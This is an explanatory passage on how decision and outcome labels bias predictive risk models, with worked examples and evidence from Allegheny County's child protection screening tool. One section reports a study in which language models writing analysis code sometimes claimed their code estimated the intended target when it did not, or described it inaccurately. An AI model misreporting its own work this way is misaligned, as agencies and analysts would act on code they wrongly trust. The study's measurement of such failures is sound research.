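Bias reversal requires four conditions: labels exist only for the cases officials chose, officials used a lower threshold for one group, they saw information that the data lack, and the findings are correct. Changing the benefits example shows how much the reversal depends on the last two conditions.

Suppose the official could not tell riskier claimants from safer ones and investigated a random half of group A. She would have found about 200 violations in 500 investigations, a rate of 0.4, the same as in group B. Her prejudice would still have led her to investigate twice as many people in group B as in group A, but it would not have biased the model of findings for or against either group.

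Suppose she can tell them apart again, but her findings are unreliable. Of the 1,000 people in group B, 600 have done nothing wrong. If she wrongly records a violation for one in three of them, group B has 600 recorded violations instead of 400, and its score rises to 0.6, the same as group A's. If she does so for half of them, the score is 0.7 and group B looks riskier than group A. Label bias can therefore cancel the reversal and, at a higher error rate, make the model inherit the bias of past decisions again.

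Rambachan and Roth say they rule such errors out. In their setting, label bias would mean police fabricating evidence against African Americans or ignoring evidence against white people. That surely happens, but a search usually shows whether there is a weapon in the bag. Neglect and fraud are harder to establish. A caseworker who is quick to suspect a certain kind of family when a report comes in may also be quick to uphold the allegation five weeks later, and her conclusion is the label. An agency that trains a model on such findings can't assume that the reversal will protect anyone.

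The form of the prejudice matters too. Rambachan and Roth assume that officials judge risk correctly but apply a lower threshold to one group. They warn that the results may differ if officials hold false stereotypes or judge one group's risk less accurately than another's. The results still hold if officials' estimates contain random error, as long as the error is unrelated to the true risk and to what the officials privately know, and meets a technical condition on its distribution.

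The effect of deleting the group from the data, as agencies often do with race, depends on how well the other features reveal it. If they reveal it perfectly, nothing changes, and a model of findings can still reverse the bias without using race. If they reveal it only partly, the average scores of the two groups can move in either direction. In the benefits example, the database holds nothing except the group, so deleting it gives everyone the same score. For a model of findings, that score would be 700 / 1,500, or about 0.47, which is equally too high for both groups. Developers can also use methods for missing outcomes to try to correct for the cases nobody investigated. Rambachan and Roth assume that the developer makes no such adjustment.

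### Models that beat the people they copy

A model reproduces only the pattern in its labels, though the argument also assumes that it reproduces the labels themselves. When officials decide similar cases inconsistently and nothing in the files explains the difference, the model gives those cases a score in between. This removes the inconsistency, so the scores may be better than the decisions used to train the model.

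Psychologists have known for decades that a simple formula fitted to a judge's ratings can predict outcomes better than the judge does. Using the formula in place of the judge is called bootstrapping. *The Robust Beauty of Improper Linear Models in Decision Making* (Dawes, 1979) gathered several studies that compared the two. In one, an admissions committee at the University of Oregon rated applicants for graduate study, and the faculty later rated the same people as students. The committee's ratings had a correlation of 0.19 with the faculty's later ratings, where 0 would mean no relationship and 1 a perfect one. A formula fitted to the committee's ratings reached 0.25.

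For a further comparison, Dawes and a colleague, Bernard Corrigan, built thousands of formulas with random weights, fixing in advance only whether each factor should count for or against a person. They also tried giving every factor the same weight. The figures below are correlations with what later happened.

| What the judges predicted | Judges | Formula copying the judges | Random weights | Equal weights |
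|---|---|---|---|---|
| Whether a patient was neurotic or psychotic | 0.28 | 0.31 | 0.30 | 0.34 |
| Students' grades (judges in Illinois) | 0.33 | 0.50 | 0.51 | 0.60 |
| Students' grades (judges in Oregon) | 0.37 | 0.43 | 0.51 | 0.60 |
| Later faculty ratings at Oregon | 0.19 | 0.25 | 0.39 | 0.48 |

The copies beat the judges every time, but random weights did about as well as the copies or better, and equal weights beat both. The judges were useful because they knew which factors mattered and in which direction, but the particular weights they put on those factors added nothing. So if a model of an agency's caseworkers outperforms them, this is evidence that consistency helps, but not that the caseworkers' weights, which the model has copied, were good.

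The gain is also smaller for professionals than the early studies suggest. *The Success of Linear Bootstrapping Models* (Kaufmann and Wittmann, 2016) combined 35 studies covering 52 tasks. The formula was more accurate than the person it copied in 42 of the tasks, and it raised the correlation with the right answer by 0.07 on average. The gain was 0.12 over novices but only 0.03 over experts, with a margin of error that included zero. In one task close to public-sector work, five social workers predicted which psychiatric patients would become violent in their first week in hospital, and formulas copying them improved the correlation by 0.03. Correcting a subset of the studies for measurement error produced a larger overall gain.

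### Inconsistency as an accidental experiment

Dawes's formulas removed random error. Cowgill argues that random error can also help a model correct a bias, provided the label includes something the biased person did not decide.

In his paper's model, a recruiter must choose one of two candidates to interview. One is strong but unconventional and would pass the interview with a probability of, say, 0.6. The other is conventional and would pass with probability 0.2. The recruiter prefers the conventional type, but her mood and other accidents sometimes lead her to pick the unconventional one. The data record who got a job offer, and anyone she did not interview counts as zero.

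Suppose the recruiter sees 100 such pairs and picks the unconventional candidate 30 times. This produces 18 offers for unconventional candidates (30 × 0.6) and 14 for conventional ones (70 × 0.2). Because she interviewed some of each type, a model trained on these offers can compare their success rates. It ranks the unconventional type higher and picks it every time, so 100 interviews produce 60 offers, compared with the recruiter's 32.

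If she picks the unconventional candidate only 10 times, there are 6 offers for that type and 18 for the other. The model then always picks the conventional candidate and gets 20 offers, fewer than the recruiter's 24, because it has removed the lucky exceptions that used to let some strong candidates through. In general, with q as the share of times she picks the better type, and p₁ and p₀ as the two types' chances of passing, the model corrects her bias only if

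q × p₁ > (1 − q) × p₀.

With these numbers, the tipping point is q = 0.25. Even above that point, the model underrates the unconventional candidates. Their chance of passing is three times as high, but at q = 0.3 the ratio implied by the offers is only 18 to 14. Cowgill proves that the underrating disappears completely only if the recruiter picks at random.

This would not work if the label were the recruiter's own choice, because the data would then show 30 choices of unconventional candidates against 70 of conventional ones, and the model would always pick the conventional candidate. It also fails if the interviewers are biased enough. In this example, if they pass fewer than one in three of the unconventional candidates who deserve to pass, no amount of inconsistency by the recruiter can make up for it.

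Cowgill tested the idea at a large company hiring software engineers. The company trained an algorithm on several hundred thousand past applications to predict who would get an offer. Over about a year, the algorithm scored some 40,000 new applicants and gave about 800 of them at least a 10 percent chance of an offer. Half of these 800, chosen at random, went straight to an interview, and the rest were left to the company's human screeners. The interviewers did not know about the experiment.

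Candidates whom only the algorithm would have picked were 14 percent more likely to pass the interviews than those whom both the algorithm and the screeners liked. They were also 18 percent more likely to accept an offer, and more productive once hired. The algorithm selected more women, members of racial minorities, and people without elite degrees or personal referrals. As the theory predicts, the largest gains came from candidates whom the screeners usually rejected but judged inconsistently.

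Cowgill's findings are compatible with Rambachan and Roth's, even though the company in Cowgill's study counted people it had never interviewed as zero and, on Rambachan and Roth's account, a model trained this way inherits bias. The two papers make different comparisons. Rambachan and Roth ask how a model's scores would change if the people behind the data had been more prejudiced, while Cowgill asks whether the model treats a group better than those people did. A model can inherit part of a bias and still be less biased than the officials it replaces. Cowgill adds that a model may count inexperience against applicants and still help inexperienced applicants, if the human screeners had counted it against them even more. A penalty in a model's weights therefore does not by itself show that the model makes the group worse off.

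It is hard to know how far the hiring result applies to a public agency. The company later tested candidates in interviews, and the interviewers were not the screeners and did not know who had picked each candidate. A hotline has no such test when the same agency screens the call, visits the home and writes the finding. Cowgill's theory also requires the variation in the recruiter's choices to be purely random. If a hotline worker screens in a call because of something in a teacher's voice, the choice may look random in the data but actually reflect a higher risk. Rambachan and Roth assume this kind of private knowledge, Cowgill assumes there is none, and child protection probably falls somewhere in between. An agency also does not have to rely on random variation. Li, Raymond and Bergman (2021), in *Hiring as Exploration*, built a résumé-screening algorithm that deliberately gives weight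 to candidates' upside potential, so that an employer can learn about groups it has seldom hired.

### A bias that everyone shares

Averaging more officials' estimates reduces their personal errors but leaves any error they share. Suppose each official's estimate of a person's risk is the true risk, plus an error all officials make about that person's group, plus a personal error that is as likely to be high as low. When n officials' estimates are averaged, the typical personal error shrinks in proportion to 1/√n, so an error of 0.2 for one official becomes 0.02 for the average of 100. A shared error of 0.1 stays at 0.1, and a model trained on the estimates learns it as if it were part of the true risk.

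Armstrong's *Judgmental Bootstrapping* describes a study in which Hughes asked experts to rate 500 ears of corn. The experts largely agreed with one another, which could easily have been mistaken for accuracy. A model of a typical expert matched their ratings closely but had only a small correlation with the actual yield, because the experts all put too much weight on the length of the ear.

Often some officials hold a prejudice and others do not, and its effect on a model's decisions then depends on the cut-off for acceptance. Suppose applications are assigned at random to ten officials, three of whom refuse every applicant from group B, including well-qualified people whom the other seven accept. A model trained on their decisions gives these well-qualified applicants a score of 0.7. With a cut-off of 0.5, it accepts them all, whereas the officials refused 30 percent. If six of the ten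 officials are prejudiced, the score is 0.4 and the model refuses them all, whereas the officials refused 60 percent. The score reflects the prejudice in both cases, as Rambachan and Roth's result for decision labels implies, but the cut-off removes a prejudice held by a minority of officials and applies one held by a majority to every such applicant.

St George's seems to have been closer to the second case. Cowgill suspects that bias about race or gender may often be too consistent for an algorithm to correct, even where past decisions were inconsistent about things like an applicant's degree subject. He also shows that the models best able to correct a bias match past decisions rather poorly, because the decisions they learn from were erratic. A very close match suggests that there was little inconsistency to learn from. The program's 90 to 95 percent agreement with the panel showed only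 that it had copied the selectors, though the school's administrators had taken the agreement as proof that the program could replace them.

Copying the panel's decisions in a program made the panel's bias easier to demonstrate. Collier ran the same application through the program twice in a few minutes, changing only the name and sex. The same test would have been less reliable with human selectors, who might have remembered the first version.

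## Outcomes that past decisions hid or changed

An agency that doesn't want a model to copy its officials' decisions can train it on outcomes instead, such as injuries, missed court dates or repeat calls to a hotline. Officials don't choose these outcomes, but their prejudices and priorities can still affect the labels through their past decisions. Some outcomes are recorded only if an official made a particular choice, and others would have been different if the official had chosen differently.

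### Outcomes that nobody could record

The benefits agency in the earlier example had no findings on claimants it never investigated. Outcome labels can have the same gap. *The Selective Labels Problem* (Lakkaraju, Kleinberg and colleagues, 2017) describes this gap using bail decisions. If a judge releases a defendant before trial, the court learns whether that person comes back. A defendant kept in jail has no chance to miss the court date, so the case produces no label. Training data limited to released defendants therefore includes few of the people who worried judges most.

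A hotline model that predicts foster care has this problem too, because courts place children only after an investigation. A model that predicts hospital admissions does not, because a hospital can admit a child whether or not a caseworker has visited. *Long-term Fairness with Selective Labels* (2026) also distinguishes labels that exist but stay hidden from labels that never exist. A claimant either followed the rules or broke them, even if nobody checked, but someone who was refused a loan has no chance to repay it or default.

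The gap makes it hard to tell whether a model would do better than officials. D'Amour (2025), in *Advancing evaluation of AI systems when humans make the decisions*, recalls advising a small-loans company as a graduate student. The company had repayment records only for loans its officers had approved, so it could test whether the model was right to refuse some of those loans, but not whether it was right to approve loans the officers had refused.

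Lakkaraju and colleagues proposed a partial solution, called contraction, which relies on some judges being more lenient than others. Suppose a court assigns defendants at random to two judges. Judge A releases 90 out of 100. Judge B releases 70 out of 100, and 12 of those 70 fail to return. To test a model against judge B, an analyst takes the 90 people judge A released, whose outcomes are all known, and removes the 20 the model scores as riskiest, which leaves 70, as many as judge B released. If only 8 of these 70 failed to return, the model chose better than judge B. The method works even if the judges acted on information missing from the data. But it cannot test a model that would release more people than judge A, because nobody knows what the 10 people judge A jailed would have done.

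For such cases, an analyst can at least work out a range for the difference between the officials' mistakes and a model's, using a method by Ben-Michael and colleagues that D'Amour explains. Suppose loan officers refused 200 of 1,000 applicants whom a model would have approved. On those 200, the officers made anywhere from 200 fewer mistakes than the model would have, if all the applicants would have defaulted, to 200 more, if all would have repaid. The range widens as officials refuse more people whom the model would accept. A randomised trial in which only some officials see the model's advice can narrow it, because the two groups will approve somewhat different people.

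### Outcomes that services changed

Even a complete set of outcomes can mislead if the agency's own work altered them. This is decision dependence. Let T be 1 if the agency intervened in a case and 0 if it did not, and let Y be the recorded outcome, with 1 for harm. Each family also has two possible outcomes: Y(0), what would happen without intervention, and Y(1), what would happen with it. Only one of them ever occurs. A model trained in the usual way on all past cases estimates

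E[Y | X],

the outcome to expect for a family with features X if the agency carries on as it did in the past. A hotline worker deciding whether to send someone needs a different quantity,

E[Y(0) | X],

the outcome to expect if nobody intervenes.

Take 100 families whose records look the same. If left alone, each has a 0.5 risk of serious harm to a child. The agency gave 80 of them services that cut the risk to 0.1, and left the other 20 alone. Harm then occurs in about 8 of the 80 and 10 of the 20, or 18 families in all. The model learns a risk of

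0.8 × 0.1 + 0.2 × 0.5 = 0.18.

Suppose the county investigates only when the score is above 0.3. It will screen out all families of this kind, and about 50 in every 100 will come to harm instead of 18. A second kind of family, with a risk of 0.35 and no history of receiving services, will score 0.35 and be investigated. No official showed any prejudice and every outcome in the file is correct, but the model ranks the two kinds in the wrong order because the agency had been good at helping the first.

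Past investigations can also make families look riskier than they are. If a visit brings a family to the attention of teachers and nurses, who then phone the hotline more readily, the families the agency used to investigate will have more repeat calls on record.

Replacing E[Y | X] with E[Y(0) | X] still leaves a value judgement in the label, because it assumes that the agency should help the families at greatest risk. Suppose services would cut one family's risk from 0.5 to 0.1 and another's only from 0.7 to 0.6. The second family is in more danger, but helping the first would prevent four times as much harm. An agency whose main aim is to prevent harm therefore needs to estimate Y(1) as well, though it may not need to if it gives priority to families in the worst position. Liu and colleagues argue more generally that agencies should treat a predictive system as a change in policy and judge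 it by its effect on people's lives, because an accurate forecast may not improve them.

### What happened with real hotline calls

*Counterfactual Risk Assessments, Evaluation, and Fairness*, by Coston, Mishler and colleagues, compared two models using more than 30,000 calls to the hotline in Allegheny County. The researchers trained one model on all the calls and the other only on calls the county had screened out, so that the second would estimate the risk without an investigation. The label was a new call about the child within six months. They did not use foster care as the label because it cannot show what happens to children whose cases nobody investigates.

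At the county's usual rate of screening in about half of calls, the model trained on all calls would have screened out nearly half of the very high-risk cases in which a child had gone into foster care. The other model would have screened in 73 percent of them. The researchers also measured how well each model's scores separated children who went into care from those who did not, on a scale where 0.5 is no better than guessing and 1 is perfect. The model trained on all calls scored 0.48 and the other scored 0.62, which is better but still modest.

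The usual accuracy test favoured the wrong model, the one that ignored the effect of services. This happened because the test compares scores with recorded outcomes, and services had improved many of those outcomes. The test also favoured the wrong model on artificial data, where the researchers could confirm the error because they knew what would have happened to everyone.

The evidence from Allegheny is less direct. To check the models against foster care placements, the researchers had to assume that social workers judged risk competently, so that the children they placed were in more danger. A placement is a decision label, so part of the case for the better outcome model depends on the kind of official judgement that outcome labels were meant to replace.

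Tests of fairness can go wrong for the same reason. Coston and colleagues imagine a school that uses a model to predict which students will fail an exam without a tutor. Tutoring clashes with girls' sports practice, so only boys attend, and everyone who gets a tutor passes. Even if the model's predictions are perfect, it will seem to raise more false alarms about boys, because some boys it correctly flagged passed thanks to tutoring. A developer who adjusts the model to remove this difference will make it worse. In the Allegheny data, Black families were more likely to receive an intervention, and the model that predicted risk without investigation looked badly calibrated by race under the usual test. Under a test that adjusted for interventions, it was well calibrated for both Black and white families.

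### Two ways to estimate risk without intervention

The simplest correction is to train the model only on untreated cases, where the agency did not intervene. This estimates E[Y | X, T = 0]. In the worked example, 10 of the 20 untreated families came to harm, which gives the correct estimate of 0.5.

The other standard method is inverse-propensity weighting. Let p₀(X) be the probability that the agency leaves a family with features X untreated. Each untreated family gets a weight of 1 / p₀(X), and each treated family gets a weight of zero. In the example, p₀ is 0.2, so each untreated family counts as five. The 20 untreated families represent all 100, the 10 harmed families count as 50, and the estimated risk is again 0.5. Weighting is more useful when the files contain many kinds of family, because it gives the kinds that the agency seldom left untreated their proper share of the total. Coston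 and colleagues combined both methods in their tests of accuracy. The combined estimate is reliable if the analyst has correctly modelled either the outcomes or the agency's past decisions.

Both methods need three assumptions. The first, consistency, is that the outcome recorded for an untreated family is the one it would have had without intervention, and that decisions about other families don't affect it. Coston and colleagues think this is reasonable for a hotline, since investigating one family will seldom change what happens to another. They gave all children in a family the same value of T.

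Overlap means that the agency left alone at least some families of every relevant kind. If it always investigates when a baby has a broken bone, there are no uninvestigated cases of this kind to learn from. If it investigates 99 times out of 100, the one family left alone gets a weight of 100 and can change the estimate a lot if it is unusual. Chang and Wiens (2024), in *From Biased Selective Labels to Pseudo-Labels*, point out that strict thresholds create this problem, because cases on one side of the line almost always get the same treatment. Some inconsistency in the decisions therefore makes the data more useful, as with the recruiter in Cowgill's example.

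The third assumption, conditional ignorability, is that the data include everything that influenced both the decision and the outcome. Among families with the same records, those the agency helped must have been in no more danger, on average, than those it left alone. No test on the data can confirm this. Coston and colleagues argue that it may be plausible in Allegheny, where the records cover most of what call screeners use.

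### When officials knew more than the file

Hotline workers also hear things that nobody writes down. Suppose the same 100 families have similar records, but in 80 of the calls the worker heard fear in the caller's voice. Without help, those 80 families have a risk of 0.6 and the other 20 have a risk of 0.1, so the average is still 0.5. The worker sends help to the 80, which lowers their risk to 0.1.

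Now only 2 of the 20 untreated families come to harm. Training on untreated cases gives an estimate of 0.1, and so does weighting, which turns the 2 harmed families into 10 out of 100. The uncorrected model also gives 0.1, because 8 of the treated families and 2 of the untreated ones came to harm. Neither correction changes the estimate, and an analyst comparing treated with untreated families would conclude that the services were useless. The estimate gets worse as the worker's private judgement gets better. The same kind of private knowledge produces the bias reversal that Rambachan and Roth found in models of search results.

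One response is to report a range instead of a single score. Without assumptions about the 80 treated families, all or none of them might have come to harm if left alone, so the average risk for the whole group could be anywhere from 0.02 to 0.82. *Robust Design and Evaluation of Predictive Algorithms under Unobserved Confounding* (Rambachan, Coston and Kennedy, 2022) shows how to narrow such ranges by assuming a limit on how much the treated and untreated groups can differ. If the county assumes that treated families' risk was between 0 and 0.5 higher than that of untreated families with the same records, the range shrinks to between 0.1 and 0.5.

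Researchers can base the limit on a related outcome that is available for everyone, such as whether a refused loan applicant defaulted on other debts, or on the random assignment of cases to stricter and more lenient officials. In data on personal loans from a large Australian bank, which applicants counted as low or high risk changed considerably with the limit. An analysis that ignored unrecorded information would also have made an existing credit score look more accurate for people with higher incomes. The researchers calculated how large the hidden difference would have to be to eliminate that gap, so that others can judge whether a difference of that size is plausible.

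With a range, the agency also has to make a choice that it would not see with a single score. If its threshold is 0.3, a family's range of 0.1 to 0.5 includes values on both sides. The agency will act on the top of the range if it is more worried about missing an injury, or on the bottom if it is more worried about needless visits.

Other recent methods fill in missing labels or work around them:

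- **Estimated labels.** Chang and Wiens studied medical data in which untested patients count as healthy, like the uninvestigated claimants entered as zeros in the benefits example. Their method trains a model on tested patients, uses it to estimate the missing results, and repeatedly adjusts the estimates using each patient's probability of getting a test. It reduced bias in simulations and in a partly simulated test on hospital records of sepsis, a dangerous reaction to infection. It requires that group membership affect who gets tested but have no separate effect on who is ill, and it learns nothing about kinds of patient whom doctors never test.
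- **Expert estimates.** *Learning Under Treatment-Induced Label Indeterminacy with Expert Annotations of Counterfactual Outcomes* (2026) deals with neurological patients whose treatment decisions left no observed recovery outcome. Experts estimated what would have happened, and the researchers evaluated these uncertain cases separately from those with a known result. The method requires experts whose guesses are informative. In child protection, it would also put officials' judgement back into the label, though openly.
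- **Comparisons that hold whatever the missing labels are.** Liu, Molinari and Velez (2026), in *Identification and Inference for Algorithmic Frontiers with Selective Labels*, show that analysts can sometimes prove that an existing algorithm is needlessly inaccurate without knowing the missing outcomes. In those cases they can construct another algorithm that is more accurate for both groups and no less fair. The result with no assumptions about selection applies when accuracy means the share of correct decisions and fairness means equal rates of selection. For other measures, the method needs ignorability and overlap.

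Each of these methods substitutes an assumption for the missing outcomes. A caseworker who knows why colleagues left some families alone may be better able to judge that assumption than the analyst who makes it.

### When a tool shapes its own labels

Using a model creates a feedback loop, because its scores influence who gets help and the results become training data for the next version. Suppose the county in the first worked example follows its model completely and retrains it every year on the previous year's cases. In the first year the score is 0.18, below the threshold of 0.3, so nobody gets services and half the families come to harm. The retrained model gives a score of 0.5, so everyone gets services. The harm rate falls to 0.1, the next model scores the families below the threshold, and the county withdraws help again. In the years when everyone gets help, there are no untreated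 families, so the analyst can't use that year's data to correct the estimate.

Other feedback loops settle on the wrong answer and stay there. *Runaway Feedback Loops in Predictive Policing* (Ensign, Friedler and colleagues, 2017) models a police officer who visits one of two areas each day. The more crimes the log contains for an area, the more likely the officer is to go there, and any crime the officer finds is added to the log. Every entry in the log is true, but if a visit has a 10 percent chance of finding crime in one area and an 11 percent chance in the other, the officer eventually spends practically all the time in the second. If the chances are equal, the long-run split of visits is random and depends on how many crimes the log contained for each area at the start.

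Crimes reported by residents enter the log regardless of where officers are, which weakens the effect but does not remove it. By the same reasoning, a hotline that depends on outside callers should be less exposed than a fraud team that learns only from its own investigations. Ensign and colleagues show that adjusting the data before it enters the software can stop the runaway feedback and let the system learn the true rates.

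Retraining can go wrong even if nobody's behaviour changes. In *Performative Prediction with Selective Labels*, Valdrighi, Valera and Raimundo (2026) construct a case in which a model accepts only one person in ten and then learns from the outcomes of those it accepted. Retraining moves the model as far as possible from the one that complete data would have produced. Their remedy keeps refused applicants in the training data and assumes the worst outcome within a plausible range. In a lending simulation, the remedy came close to retraining with every label. But somebody has to supply the range, and a range of 0 to 1, which is always valid, gives only a weak guarantee.

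### Risk models written by language models

Researchers have known about decision dependence for years. In November 2026, Zhang and Coston reported how 11 language models from OpenAI and Anthropic handled it when writing analysis code for child protection, health care and job training. In each setting, the code was meant to estimate E[Y(0) | X], the expected outcome without intervention for a case with characteristics X. In child protection, for example, this was a child's risk of another hotline call if the county screened out the first.

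Each request included a description of the task, an explanation of every column in the data and ten sample rows. For child protection, Zhang and Coston invented 30,000 hotline records in which screening a call in cut the average risk of another call from 0.30 to 0.10. They stated in the column descriptions that screened-in families had received services such as counselling and home visits. They varied the rest of the request in seven ways and sent each version to each model 30 times per dataset, for a total of 9,240 responses. They counted a response as correct if its code used a suitable method, such as training on untreated cases.

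The table shows the share of correct responses for six models tested in August, then for five newer ones tested in September, including GPT-6 Astra and Claude Opus 5.5.

| What the request added | Child protection: August / September | Health care: August / September | Job training: August / September |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 0% / 23% | 0% / 2% | 20% / 78% |
| How intervention affects outcomes and how staff will use the scores | 51% / 100% | 57% / 99% | 51% / 99% |
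| The same, with a brief mention of the target | 56% / 99% | 67% / 99% | 79% / 100% |
| The same, with a fuller definition of the target | 68% / 100% | 72% / 99% | 78% / 100% |
| The target in mathematical notation, and the ignorability assumption | 93% / 100% | 96% / 100% | 99% / 100% |
| An instruction to train on untreated cases, with the reason | 99% / 100% | 100% / 100% | 100% / 100% |
| The target, the assumption and the instruction | 99% / 100% | 100% / 100% | 99% / 100% |

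A few plain sentences about how services affect outcomes were enough for the five newer models. Without those sentences, results varied greatly even among these models. In child protection, Claude Opus 5.5 was correct in 24 of 30 responses and GPT-6 Astra in none. Zhang and Coston suspect that results were better for job training because its data came from a famous study that researchers often use to teach this problem, so the study may have been in the models' training data.

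Many responses described the problem correctly but included code that did not account for it. When the newer models got no added guidance, this happened in 57 percent of their responses on child protection, 40 percent on health care and 14 percent on job training. In 63 of the 86 child protection cases, the text warned that the scores did not estimate risk without intervention. An analyst who reads the warning can fix the code. Without that fix, the model marks successfully protected families as safe.

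A worse failure was to claim that the code estimated the intended target when it did not, or to describe the code inaccurately. The August models did this in 8.1 percent of responses to the three requests that explained the setting in plain language, and the September models did it in 0.15 percent.

A model could write correct code without stating the assumption that matters most. When the request told the models to train on untreated cases, nearly all of them did, but only 2.4 percent of the August models' correct responses and 21.1 percent of the September models' stated any assumption behind the method. An agency could follow such advice without asking what its hotline workers had heard on the phone.

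The test is somewhat harsh, since the basic request was for a prediction of repeat calls and did not specify "if screened out". But real requests are often just as vague. Zhang and Coston used another language model to grade the answers. In the main check of the newer models, it agreed with a human grader on whether the code was correct in 104 of 105 responses. They did not run the code or study what analysts would do with it.

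## Evidence from child protection screening

Allegheny County has used a predictive model, the Allegheny Family Screening Tool, at its child protection hotline since August 2016. Because the county has shared its data with outside researchers, more is known about the effects of its decision label than about almost any other. The county includes Pittsburgh and has 1.2 million residents. *Algorithms, Humans, and Racial Disparities in Child Protection Systems* (Rittenhouse, Putnam-Hornstein and Vaithianathan, 2026) reports that about 13.5 percent of residents are Black, but more than half of the reports the county's child protection agency receives involve a Black child. State law requires the county to investigate every allegation of abuse. The tool helps hotline staff decide whether to investigate the remaining reports, which are mostly of neglect.

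### Why the county stopped predicting repeat calls

The first version of the tool contained two models. One, trained on calls the county had screened out, predicted whether someone would report the child again within two years. The other, trained on calls the county had screened in, predicted whether the child would enter foster care within two years. Each model gave every child a score from 1 to 20, but the hotline worker saw only the family's highest score, with no indication of which event it referred to. If an older child scored 12 for foster care and 15 for a repeat call, and a younger one scored 7 and 11, the worker saw only 15.

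In November 2018 the county dropped the repeat-call model. The tool's designers gave four reasons in *Allegheny Family Screening Tool* (Vaithianathan, Kulick and colleagues, 2019). A high score could reflect a custody dispute in which relatives kept phoning about the same issue. The racial imbalance was larger in calls to the hotline than at any later stage, so a model that predicted calls gave too much weight to Black children. Hotline staff often thought calls with high scores did not need investigating. When the designers compared the scores with hospital records of injuries, the repeat-call model added nothing to the removal model.

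The county therefore replaced an outcome label with a decision label, partly to reduce a racial skew. Labels from outside an agency are not necessarily fairer, because callers make judgements too.

### Who is in the training data

The designers started with 82,211 records from April 2010 to July 2014, each pairing one child with one report. To train the second version, they used only the 45,801 records whose reports the county had investigated. The model therefore estimates a child's chance of removal if the county screens in the call, but hotline staff use it for calls they may screen out.

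If hotline workers used to investigate Black families on weaker grounds, these selective labels could lower Black families' scores through the bias reversal that Rambachan and Roth describe. But that reversal requires the decisions made after screening to be sound. Rittenhouse and colleagues cite Michigan research by Baron and colleagues, which found that calls about Black children were 55 percent more likely to lead to foster care than calls about white children with the same potential for future maltreatment. Call screeners accounted for at most 19 percent of that gap, and most of it arose in the later decisions that a removal label records. Allegheny may differ from Michigan, but the county cannot count on selective labels to offset bias in those later decisions.

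The designers' method kept 126 of 451 possible variables, including ones on earlier reports, jail records, juvenile probation and use of mental health services. Race was not among them. The model scored 0.76 at separating children who entered foster care from those who did not, on a scale where 0.5 is no better than guessing. It scored 0.74 for Black children and 0.77 for others. The designers also corrected the first version's accuracy estimate, which had been too high because some siblings were in both the training and test data.

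### How a score becomes a recommendation

A score of 20 means that the child's estimated chance of removal is in the top 5 percent, 19 means the next 5 percent, and so on. The score is a rank and is easy to misread. Fewer than half of the children who score 20 are later removed.

At first, the county required staff to screen in the highest-scoring calls unless a supervisor overrode the requirement. The second version kept this rule and added one for low scores. If any child in the family scored 18 or more and the family included a child young enough to qualify, the software set the decision to "screen in", and a supervisor who disagreed had to give written reasons. If every score was below 11 and every child was at least 12 years old, the software recommended screening out. In 2019, the high-risk rule covered 24 percent of reports and the low-risk rule covered 4 percent. Scores of 18 to 20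 account for 15 percent of child records, but one high-scoring child can bring a whole family under the high-risk rule.

The county has since widened the low-risk rule to families in which no score is above 12 and every child is at least seven, according to *Summarizing Recent Research on Predictive Risk Models in Child Welfare* (2024), a review by the county's Department of Human Services. Under either rule, the hotline worker sees the words "high-risk protocol" or "low-risk protocol" instead of a number. Supervisors can still override the protocol, and in an early study that the department cites, they did so for about a quarter of the mandatory screen-ins.

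These cut-offs contain a value judgement separate from the one in the label. Because the score is a rank, a cut-off of 18 doesn't show what chance of removal the county considers high enough to justify an investigation. A similar tool in Colorado displays the probabilities, which are 14 percent for a score of 15 and 48 percent for a score of 20. By the threshold formula given earlier, an agency that investigated at 14 percent would be treating a missed removal case as about six times as bad as a needless investigation, while one that waited for 48 percent would be treating them as almost equally bad.

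### A judge's order as a sign of danger

The county department describes the target as "safety issues so significant that a judge will order" the child's removal from home. The argument for this label is that nobody can observe all maltreatment, that removal is often a last resort, and that a court orders it only when concerns about a child's safety are imminent and unresolved. The department also points out that the investigators and caseworkers who handle a case after screening never see the score, so it cannot directly influence their decision to seek removal.

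The label reflects more than one caseworker's opinion because a judge is involved, but judges can rule only on cases that the agency brings. The score also indirectly affects the label by influencing which families the agency investigates. Vaithianathan and colleagues acknowledge "valid concerns" that such a model may predict how the system will respond to a family rather than the danger to a child.

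To test this, the researchers linked the county's reports to records from the children's hospital that most local families use. They compared children whose reports met the high-risk rule with all other reported children. The table shows odds ratios for a later hospital visit, where 1 means no difference between the groups.

| Reason for hospital visit | All children | Black children | Other children |
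|---|---|---|---|
| Any injury | 1.73 | 1.41 | 1.89 |
| Injury suggesting abuse | 1.46 | 1.23 | 1.60 |
| Suicide or self-harm | 1.71 | 1.30 | 2.23 |
| Cancer (a check, since abuse does not cause it) | 1.23 | 0.90 | 1.68 |

Children with high risk scores had more injuries, so a model trained on removals carries some information about physical harm. But the link between scores and harm was weaker for Black children for every kind of harm in the table. One would expect this if their removals depended less on danger and more on something else, but a difference in how often families use hospitals could produce the same pattern.

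The cancer check is less reassuring than the designers suggest. They report no strong correlation between cancer and the scores, which is true for all children combined. But among children who were not Black, the odds ratio was 1.68 (margin of error 1.16 to 2.43), slightly higher than the figure for injuries suggesting abuse. Few children have cancer, so this may be chance, but it may also mean that the score partly reflects poor health or frequent contact with public services.

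As of October 2026, Allegheny County's public web page *Allegheny Family Screening Tool* describes the score differently, as an estimate of the likelihood of "a child experiencing harm within two years", and does not mention removal. The label itself does not appear to have changed. The county department described it as removal alone in 2024, and so do Rittenhouse and colleagues in a paper revised in May 2026. Two of that paper's three authors built the tool. Like the name "neglect risk score" in the earlier example, the new wording makes a forecast of official decisions look like a fact about the family.

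### What caseworkers write on forms and in notes

Caseworkers record their impressions of a family long before a case reaches court. *How to Train a (Bad) Algorithmic Caseworker* (Saxena, Repaci and colleagues, 2022) studied how consistent these records are. It used about 2,000 older cases from Washington State, in which caseworkers filled in a standard form, the Washington Assessment of Risk Model, and also wrote notes in their own words. More than 30 states have adopted the form, and developers have used its data in newer algorithms. The study did not examine the Allegheny tool.

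Saxena and colleagues compared the ratings on the form with numerical codes that earlier researchers had derived from the notes. The form recorded no risk from the home in 31.5 percent of cases where the notes described an unsafe home, and no risk from a lack of basic resources in 22.6 percent of cases where the notes described such a lack. The form also sometimes recorded more risk than the notes indicated. It showed at least a moderate risk related to self-protection in 45 percent of cases where the notes indicated that the child could protect themselves.

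Saxena and colleagues stress that these figures do not show that the form was wrong, because the same caseworker usually produced both records. A caseworker might rate sexual abuse as a high risk on the form because it had happened, then write in the notes that the child was now safe because the mother had made the abuser leave. The two records contain different information, so a developer who uses only the form because it is already in numbers loses the caseworker's explanation.

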